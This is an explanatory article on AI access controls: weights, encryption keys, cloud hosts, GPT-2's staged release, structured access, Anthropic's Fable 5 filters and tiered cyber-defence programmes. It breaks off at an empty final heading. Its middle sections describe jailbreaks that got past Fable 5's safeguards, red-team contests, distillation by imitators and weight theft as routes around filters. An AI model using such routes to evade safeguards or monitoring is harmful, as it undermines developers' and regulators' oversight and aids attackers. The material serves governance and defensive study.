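# Who can run a powerful AI model: structured access, shared keys, vetoes and shutdown

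## What it takes to run a model, and where permission can be required

Access restrictions on AI models are the technical, contractual and legal arrangements that determine who can run a model and on what conditions. A company may keep a new model for its own staff, offer it to the public over the internet, reserve some of its abilities for vetted customers, or publish it for anyone to download. For the most capable systems, researchers have proposed stricter schemes in which several parties each hold part of a key or must all agree before the model runs. The usual aim is to prevent misuse. For example, a model that helps maintainers find flaws in their software can also help attackers find them. Access restrictions also affect how easily anyone can switch a model off, who can study it, and how much power those who control access have.

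### Weights, chips and keys

Current AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of small connected units. Training repeatedly adjusts the strength of each connection until the network does its job well. These strengths are the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that holds nearly everything training produced. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Copying the finished weights costs no more than copying any other large file.

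Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured the files at about 1,561 gigabytes, so the whole model fits on a two-terabyte consumer drive.

Using the file is harder than storing it. Inference means running a trained model to get an output. A language model produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and K3 uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token. To do this at a useful speed, the weights have to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set-up guide for a program that serves models, recommends two servers with Nvidia H200 chips. A mid-sized company could rent these, though they are far more powerful than a laptop. Serving the public takes much more computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that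 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its capacity. So whoever has the weights and enough chips can run the model, and the supply of chips limits how many people it can serve at once.

Encryption adds a third requirement, a key. It turns information into a coded form that only the holder of the right key can read, so a thief who copies encrypted weights without the key cannot run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the multiplications inside a model need the actual values of the weights. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are not yet practical at this scale. A machine must therefore hold the weights in readable form at some point, and someone must first release the key. This matters for most schemes for controlling access, because any condition on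 releasing the key is also a condition on running the model.

### The path of one request

Most people who use AI never handle a model's weights, because they use the model through an app or an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that stays on someone else's computers. At least three parties are involved. The developer trained the model and usually owns it, the cloud host supplies the machines, and the user sends the request. Some AI companies fill more than one of these roles by running their own data centres. A role can also be split. Cohere's *Security Model*, for instance, distinguishes the infrastructure provider, the software layer that loads the model, and the company that operates the service. A regulator is not directly involved in running the model, but acts by giving orders to one of the other parties.

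When someone types a question into an application built on a hosted model, the request carries a credential that identifies an account. The developer can refuse the request at this point if the account is closed, unpaid, or not cleared for that model. If the account is in order, a server decrypts the text and splits it into tokens. A filter, which is software separate from the model, may then block the request because of what it asks for. The filter can also check the model's answer on its way back to the user.

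The host is the next party that can refuse. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models from many developers, Amazon's cloud division AWS copies each model into accounts that the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts, according to AWS's *Data protection*. AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own rules and the developer's, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For certain models, AWS grants access only if the customer lets AWS share data with the developer. Hosts can also use their administrative controls to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service, even if the user and the developer object.

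*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries for regulators, much as airlines must verify passengers' identities and deny boarding in specified cases. A cloud company would keep records, check customers' identities, and withhold computing power from those who break the rules. It could also disable a system that was behaving dangerously. According to the paper, billing and usage data are probably enough for the company to tell training from inference and to measure the amount of computing. But the company can't tell from those data what a customer trained a model on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. To find out, the company would need access to the customer's code and data, or new techniques for verifying facts about them without seeing them.

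If a model's weights are encrypted, running it also requires the decryption key. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which the developer stores the weights encrypted and only one small program, the loader, handles them in readable form. The loader runs in an enclave, a protected area of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read its contents. Before the loader gets the key, the hardware must produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. A separate key server checks the attestation and releases the key only if the software is the approved version. Anthropic presented this as early research and suggested that outside parties could run their own key servers. A small extension of the design would divide one key among several holders.

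Finally, the loader sends the readable weights and the user's tokens to the chips. In Anthropic's design, the loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed. The chips compute the answer, the loader encrypts it, and it returns to the user through the API server. A chip could in principle enforce limits on computing itself, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists such hardware among the field's unsolved problems and describes many of the tools in its catalogue as hypothetical. For now, controlling chips mostly means controlling who can buy or rent them.

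Anyone along this path can block a request by refusing it, but some checkpoints are easier to bypass than others. Someone who steals the weights avoids the account checks and filters, and is bound by a host's rules only when renting machines from a host that has them. Encryption still protects the weights if the thief doesn't have the key, and the thief always needs chips to run the model. An employee of the developer can be in much the same position as the thief. For models with dangerous abilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may wish to lock the weights away from its own staff from the start of training. Guarding against theft is partly a precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no publicly confirmed case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but it casts doubt on whether AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

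### Which releases a developer can take back

All of these checkpoints assume that the developer has kept the weights. Developers can choose among many options between secrecy and giving everything away. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access and described a tension along the scale between concentrating power and mitigating risks. The table below draws on a similar scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and adds a row for partners who receive a copy.

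| Choice | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Google's Flamingo | Yes: nothing has left |
| Copies for vetted partners | The weights, under an agreement | Full-size GPT-2, mid-2019 | Only if every partner complies |
| Public app | Use through one interface | Midjourney v7 | Yes, for future use |
| Public API | Use from their own software | Claude 4 | Yes, for future use |
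| API with fine-tuning | Use, plus further training on their own data | GPT-5 | Yes, for future use |
| Open weights | A copy to run and alter | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | No |

A developer that closes its API ends direct use of the model, but it cannot recall the answers it has already sent out. Some of those may have been used for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. While the API is open, the developer can correct a fault for every user at once. With open weights, the developer can neither end direct use nor correct every copy. A site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies on other people's disks remain, and nobody has to install the developer's corrections. Because the safeguards are also fairly easy to remove and the files cross borders freely, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*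 (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models disappeared from service because of the US government's security concerns. A month later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as a model anyone could download, and Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* contrasted the two events. Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, was at first available only through Moonshot's own apps and API, so Moonshot could still have withdrawn it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the company published the weights in early November and that Huawei announced support for running the model on Huawei chips. No order to Moonshot can now bring back downloaded copies. This benefits a hospital or small company that has built something on the model, since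 nobody can take the model away from them either.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

The first widely debated case of a developer holding back a language model began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that wrote unusually coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was releasing only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. MIT Technology Review reported that some outside researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

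OpenAI then released larger and larger versions of GPT-2, pausing after each to see what people did with it, an approach that became known as a staged release. It released a model of 124 million weights in February, one of 355 million in May and one of 774 million in August. Meanwhile, it worked with four research organisations that studied the models, including the full version, which was still unreleased. OpenAI released the full version on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

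The partners' findings were mixed. In a Cornell survey, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI still released it, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That phrase deserves some caution because OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat, and a developer cannot directly see what people do with weights they have downloaded.

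The delay also did not stop others from building GPT-2 themselves. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. OpenAI had written in February that some researchers could reproduce its results, and that holding back would limit how many did so at first and give others time to discuss the consequences. Judged by that aim, the staged release did reasonably well. But it controlled only the timing, since OpenAI could halt later stages but could not take back weights it had already published. For GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, OpenAI kept the weights and gave approved users access through an API. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, treats this as an early example of letting people use a tool while withholding the means to copy it.

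### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about access often run together three questions that can have different answers for the same model.

Permission to use a model applies to the person sending the request. Accounts, identity checks and filters enforce it, and permission can differ between customers.

Permission to run a model concerns the model itself, regardless of who is using it. For an ordinary hosted model, the developer and the host agree once, when they put it into service, and don't have to consent again to each user's question. If the weights are encrypted, the operator of the key server must also agree whenever a machine loads them. A stricter system could require approval for every run. Anthropic mentions one possible version, in which inference could not start without approval from a safety filter.

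The party that can stop a running model often has no part in the other two decisions. A host, for example, may be able to cut the power even if it takes no interest in who the users are. The developer may be unable to stop the model alone. On Bedrock, the copies run in accounts that only AWS can access, so the developer needs AWS to stop them. With open weights, stopping a copy is up to whoever runs it or owns the machine it runs on.

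Refusing a key prevents new copies of a model from starting, but it doesn't stop copies that are already running. If a key server refuses its key at noon, a machine that loaded the weights at eleven keeps running because it already holds them in readable form. A shutdown also has to end every running copy within someone's control.

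## Serving a model without handing it over

OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API, which let it change its mind later about access to the model, an option it had given up with GPT-2. Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, developed a general theory of such arrangements and called them structured access. Under structured access, a developer has to prevent people from using the model harmfully, whether or not the harm is intended. The developer also has to prevent them from escaping that restriction, either by altering the model or by learning enough about it to build an unrestricted copy.

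Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, then publishes the weights and the training code. The refusals may work well at first, but anyone with the files can train the model a little further until it stops refusing, or repeat the original training without the safety steps. Shevlane therefore separates use controls, which govern what people do with a model, from modification and reproduction controls, which protect the use controls.

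Developers can build use controls into the model itself or into the procedure for accessing it. A developer who doesn't want a language model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data, but this would probably also make the model worse at answering harmless medical questions. Or the developer could leave the texts in, ask customers what they want the model for, and turn away anyone who plans to use it for diagnosis.

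### Why a service and not a download

A file of weights is information that people can inspect, copy and pass on. It is also a tool that does useful work when run on the right computer. Publishing the file gives away both, while a hosted service lets people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

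Publishing only part of the information does not achieve the same thing. In 2019, Microsoft researchers released DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Shevlane argues that a user who knows enough to put a technology to good use nearly always knows enough to misuse it. He doesn't count the staged release of GPT-2 as structured access either, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, harmful or not, and nothing stopped people from modifying them.

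Developers can also try to build restrictions into software that runs on the customer's own machine. Shevlane reviewed several methods. A licence key can expire. A technique called MimosaNet adds weights that have no effect until someone alters the model, which then performs drastically differently. Another technique trains a model to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key, which trusted hardware can store. Shevlane called this approach an uphill struggle, because the developer can't see what happens on someone else's computer and the user has a copy to tamper with. Some products must run locally anyway. A self-driving car, for example, can't rely on an internet connection.

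With a hosted model, the developer can watch for violations, cut off the people responsible and change the rules later. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connected this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become clear, nobody can reverse them. If a hosted model turns out to be doing damage, the developer can still restrict or withdraw it. But somebody has to run the servers, which many academic laboratories can't afford to do. Shevlane suggested a shared hosting platform for these laboratories, with expert staff who would decide who could use which abilities.

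### The parts of a controlled service

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, alongside a restricted model called Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the models' abilities and risks. They differ in their safeguards. The public got Fable 5 with all of them, and a small group of organisations that defend important software got Mythos 5 with some of them lifted.

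A service like this first authenticates each request by checking whose account it comes from. The account determines which safeguards apply. For example, Anthropic planned to let selected biologists use the model with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on. A developer can only sort users by what it knows about them. When the US government barred foreign nationals from both models on 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to both for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

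Usage rules then set out what each account may do. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 allowed harmless uses such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned spam, and left cases such as writing social media posts for individual review. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and other work that helps attackers far more than defenders. The service aims to block all of it.
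- **High-risk dual use:** work that professionals and criminals both do, such as breaking into a system to test its defences. The service aims to block this too.
- **Low-risk dual use:** work that tends towards defence, such as scanning systems that are open to the public. The service allows many of these requests and blocks a large share.
- **Benign:** debugging, installing security updates, studying for a certificate. The service should allow these.

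The second group shows that rules of this kind cannot settle who is asking or with whose permission. A request from a tester whom a company has hired to break into its systems may look exactly like one from an attacker, so Anthropic blocks this work in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

Under Anthropic's rule, the service should block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. It should let Fable 5 find the rest, because defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about those flaws. The boundary therefore moves whenever a competitor releases a widely available model that can find more flaws.

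Filters enforce the rules. Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the building of frontier AI models. The cybersecurity filters work in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate language model trained to recognise misuse. The two results together determine whether the service blocks the conversation.

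In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. API customers get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback. At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic sets the filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. A wide margin makes it less likely that a harmful request gets through. It also limits the harm from small failures, because someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material from the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would annoy users.

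Because users of a hosted model see only its answers, a developer can also weaken the model without telling them. Anthropic initially limited the use of Fable 5 for building frontier AI models by making it less effective on those requests. The day after the launch, Willison (2026) passed on another writer's complaint that users would never know when this happened. A day later, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that these requests visibly switch to an Opus model, as in the other restricted areas.

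Rate limits cap how much an account can use a model. Shevlane recommends them partly as a check on copying, since someone imitating a model needs many of its answers. Anthropic rationed Fable 5 on its subscription plans, though it gave a shortage of computing capacity as the reason. Per-account limits are less effective against someone who controls many accounts.

Logging catches misuse that no single request reveals, such as an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' clouds. It has promised not to train models on this data and to record every time staff look at it. Some business customers object to any retention. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model's successor, describes a planned alternative in which automated monitoring runs on data stored in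 the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use the newer model with no retention, so this safeguard does not cover their traffic.

The last part, revocation, can be narrow or broad. Anthropic can disable one tool for an account that shows signs of misuse, close the account, or change what the model does for everybody. After the launch, it tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filter and later adjusted the biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests.

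### How well the layers hold

Users may still find ways of prompting the model that get past these safeguards, known as jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of forbidden tasks. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It said it aimed to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely.

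Stacking several layers of defense helps because an attack must get past all of them. If the model's refusals, the filters and the later monitoring each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were independent, only one attack in a thousand would escape all three. In practice the misses are not independent, because attackers look for methods that defeat several layers at once. More than one in a thousand would therefore get through, but still fewer than would get past any single layer.

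Anthropic tested the cybersecurity safeguards in several ways before the launch. In one test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and it could go back or start again after a block. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8, and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic also ran a contest that offered outsiders rewards for jailbreaks. In the public part, people made about 100,000 attempts and found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. The contest is limited evidence because the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar filters, and they could neither automate their attacks heavily nor rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do.

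The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got further. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about attacking computer systems. After about two more days, their method sometimes got the model to complete several steps of an attack, but it did not work reliably on long tasks. AISI was still working on it when Fable 5 went on sale, and cautioned that the time it had spent did not indicate how strong the safeguards were.

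Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which would stop most people. A patient, well-funded group can attack for longer, so stopping it depends on Anthropic noticing the attack and repairing the filters.

The first public test of a repair came almost immediately, when researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to the government's order of 12 June. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's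 AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic announced the repair 18 days after the order. Fable 5 was offline throughout, so the episode is little evidence of how quickly the company can repair a filter while attackers are using the model.

Anthropic's defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. The company has since built that comparison into a draft scale that grades jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much a technique adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other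 tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get a 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, a restriction on a model loses its value once people can get the restricted ability elsewhere.

### Theft and imitation

Someone could get the same ability outside the service by stealing the weights. The stolen copy would run without Fable 5's accounts, filters and logs, and the thief could probably train it to stop refusing requests. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, the thief would not end up with a safer public version.

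Anthropic wrote in the system card that a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such attackers were giving priority to this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. This is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, so a thief would have had more to gain from it. Structured access therefore protects much better against ordinary customers than against a hostile government, which the developer has to keep out with conventional computer security.

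An imitator can distill a model without breaking in, by paying for access and training another model on the answers. This is awkward for the original developer, because it sells those answers. Anthropic had already found large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries, and it released Fable 5 with a filter for them. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so suspected imitators still receive answers. The filter also has to distinguish imitators from legitimate customers who send many varied requests.

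An imitator can learn only from the answers the service lets through. Ordinary answers show skill at programming or reasoning, but the service blocks answers that would show a forbidden ability, so distillation is a poor way to copy that ability directly. Anthropic worries instead that a rival could use Fable 5's answers to build a nearly equal general model, then release it without comparable safeguards.

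### How far behind the open-weight models are

A restriction also stops being effective if another developer independently builds an equally capable model and publishes the weights. To measure how long this takes, researchers test a leading open-weight model, find an earlier closed model that scored about the same, and count the months between the two releases. They can't tell from this count how much of the catching up came from distillation.

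Cybersecurity has the most detailed figures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months in AISI's tests.

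CAISI's own evaluation also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a February model, in cybersecurity. Overall, it matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The four-month figure is more credible because two government laboratories reached the same result on cybersecurity. The gap in June was still large, and CAISI rated GLM-5.2 significantly below the strongest closed American models.

Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, has newer figures for particular abilities.

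| Measured by | Date in 2026 | Ability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Overall index | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | July | Overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |

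The October figure is for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. It doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. The earlier figures also don't predict the later ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity that AISI had seen, and in July AISI said it could not tell from its results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

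These lags are all measured from one release to another. Developers have their models for some time before releasing them, so the lag behind the best model inside a closed laboratory is longer. Abilities also take longer to reach people without access to servers. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year.

Once an open-weight model has caught up, it is often cheaper to use. AISI compared the costs of Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 on tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, each task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, though other hosts may charge different prices for GLM-5.2. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of the open-weight models.

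The lag depends partly on decisions by the companies that publish weights. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. By October, GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

### Whether a few months are worth having

Restricting access to a model can be worthwhile even if open-weight models catch up within months, because some defensive work lasts longer than the restriction. If defenders find and repair a flaw during that time, an attacker who later obtains an equally capable model will not find it in an updated system. For this reason, AISI describes the lag as preparation time.

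Anthropic's releases in 2026 followed that plan. In April it gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Two months later it released Fable 5 to the public with the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities blocked. Anthropic reported that Project Glasswing had helped defenders secure critical software. A delay like this helps only if the right defenders get access early and have enough staff to fix the flaws the model finds.

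The argument is weaker for biology. Laboratories that make DNA to order could use the time to improve how they screen orders, which Shevlane cites as an earlier practice similar to structured access. But no software update can make a population resistant to a new disease. The lag may also differ in biology, since AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other abilities.

Even in software, a repair protects people only after it reaches them. Open-source projects often publish corrected code before they ship the update, which can show attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Because the fixes revealed the flaws, the model did not have to match the best closed models at discovering them. A lead of six or seven months over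 open-weight models doesn't help defenders much against such attacks unless they also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

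## Vetting users and sorting them into tiers

A restricted release gives defenders a head start only if the developer can let them in while keeping attackers out. Since a defender's request can look the same as an attacker's, developers running trusted-access programmes vet the user as well as the request. Applicants tell the developer who they are, where they work and what they want the model for. If the developer approves, it relaxes some safeguards for that account or gives the applicant access to a model that other customers can't use. In return, the user accepts closer monitoring and stricter rules, and the developer can withdraw the access.

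Anthropic and OpenAI started cybersecurity programmes of this kind in 2026. Anthropic began by choosing a few dozen organisations, while OpenAI let individuals verify themselves. By December the programmes were much more alike.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

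The announcement named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

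On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new members included power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

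The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Many still needed repair, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

Organisations that Anthropic had not chosen spent two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which is more than any company could pick by hand. In August, Anthropic opened a narrower route that let customers on its Enterprise plan have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, as described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

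On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications. The programme previously had a single level of access, which relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all including Mythos models, and members of Project Glasswing are moving into the highest.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI announced its own programme on 5 February 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could verify their identity to have less of their security work blocked, and a few invited teams could use more permissive models. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers, and users in the highest could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security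 work and to analyse compiled software without the source code.

OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted to replace manual decisions with objective criteria and automated checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. A source told Axios for *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) that government agencies went through the same vetting as companies. The criteria still left OpenAI plenty of discretion. One factor listed on its June help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is hard to measure objectively.

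By May the programme had three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated the difference with a flaw that was already public. The default GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploited the flaw. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 wrote the code and a test server to run it on, but would not try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for specialists, also built a tool to try the code on a live website. OpenAI said this model was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, and not much more capable.

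In August, OpenAI reorganised the tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users a general-purpose model without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

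Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because the general-purpose model still refused them. The test did not cover everyday defensive work, where Blue may help much more. But the figures suggest that wrongly approving someone for Red is far more dangerous than wrongly approving them for Blue.

By early December 2026, the two companies offered these levels:

| Level | Who can get it | Intended work | Some of the limits |
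|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with general-purpose models | Hardware security key for individuals |
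| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Applicants with separate approval | Advanced testing with models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber | Only systems they may lawfully test |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with further approval | Advanced testing with a newer model | Only from approved internet addresses |

### Getting in, and what it costs

When a small firm that tests other companies' defences wants Red Team Access, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires an administrator to apply for the whole firm and give its legal name, address and registration number. The firm must describe its work and provide evidence that it does it, such as a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. A firm without a credential of that sort needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report or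 client reference. The firm must also attest to its own security, including company-controlled devices and background checks on staff.

Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, compared with two days for Defense Access. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews every applicant together with the US government. A firm that does not qualify for one tier can get a lower one while it waits.

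Anthropic still prohibits approved users in every tier from using the model for extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data, and it keeps its biology safeguards on. A separate programme vets life scientists. The testing firm's approval covers only its own systems, so it must apply again before using the model for clients. Anthropic may then let the firm's staff use the model on a client's behalf, provided that the client gets only finished work and never prompts the model. OpenAI also allowed only internal use at first. In June it started a partner programme that lets security companies build the model into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

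Members also give up some privacy, because Anthropic keeps their data by default and has people review automated warnings. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support this kind of review, so Anthropic's programme is available there only to organisations with an exemption. OpenAI warned in April that it might see less of what users do on other companies' platforms, but it later announced both Daybreak tiers for Bedrock in *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026).

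Businesses that apply to OpenAI also take on legal risk. Under OpenAI's terms, a false statement on the form is a serious breach of contract. The customer may not share its credentials, and if they are misused, it must cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

Either company can withdraw access. Anthropic can narrow or end it if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund if it thinks this is necessary for the safety of its services or its business. Some withdrawals are automatic. An organisation that exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's API loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Individuals who stop using their hardware key can lose their Daybreak approval and have to apply again.

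Users can also lose access without having done anything wrong. After finding a fault in its own verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, apologised, and told the users to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

### The unauthorised users of April 2026

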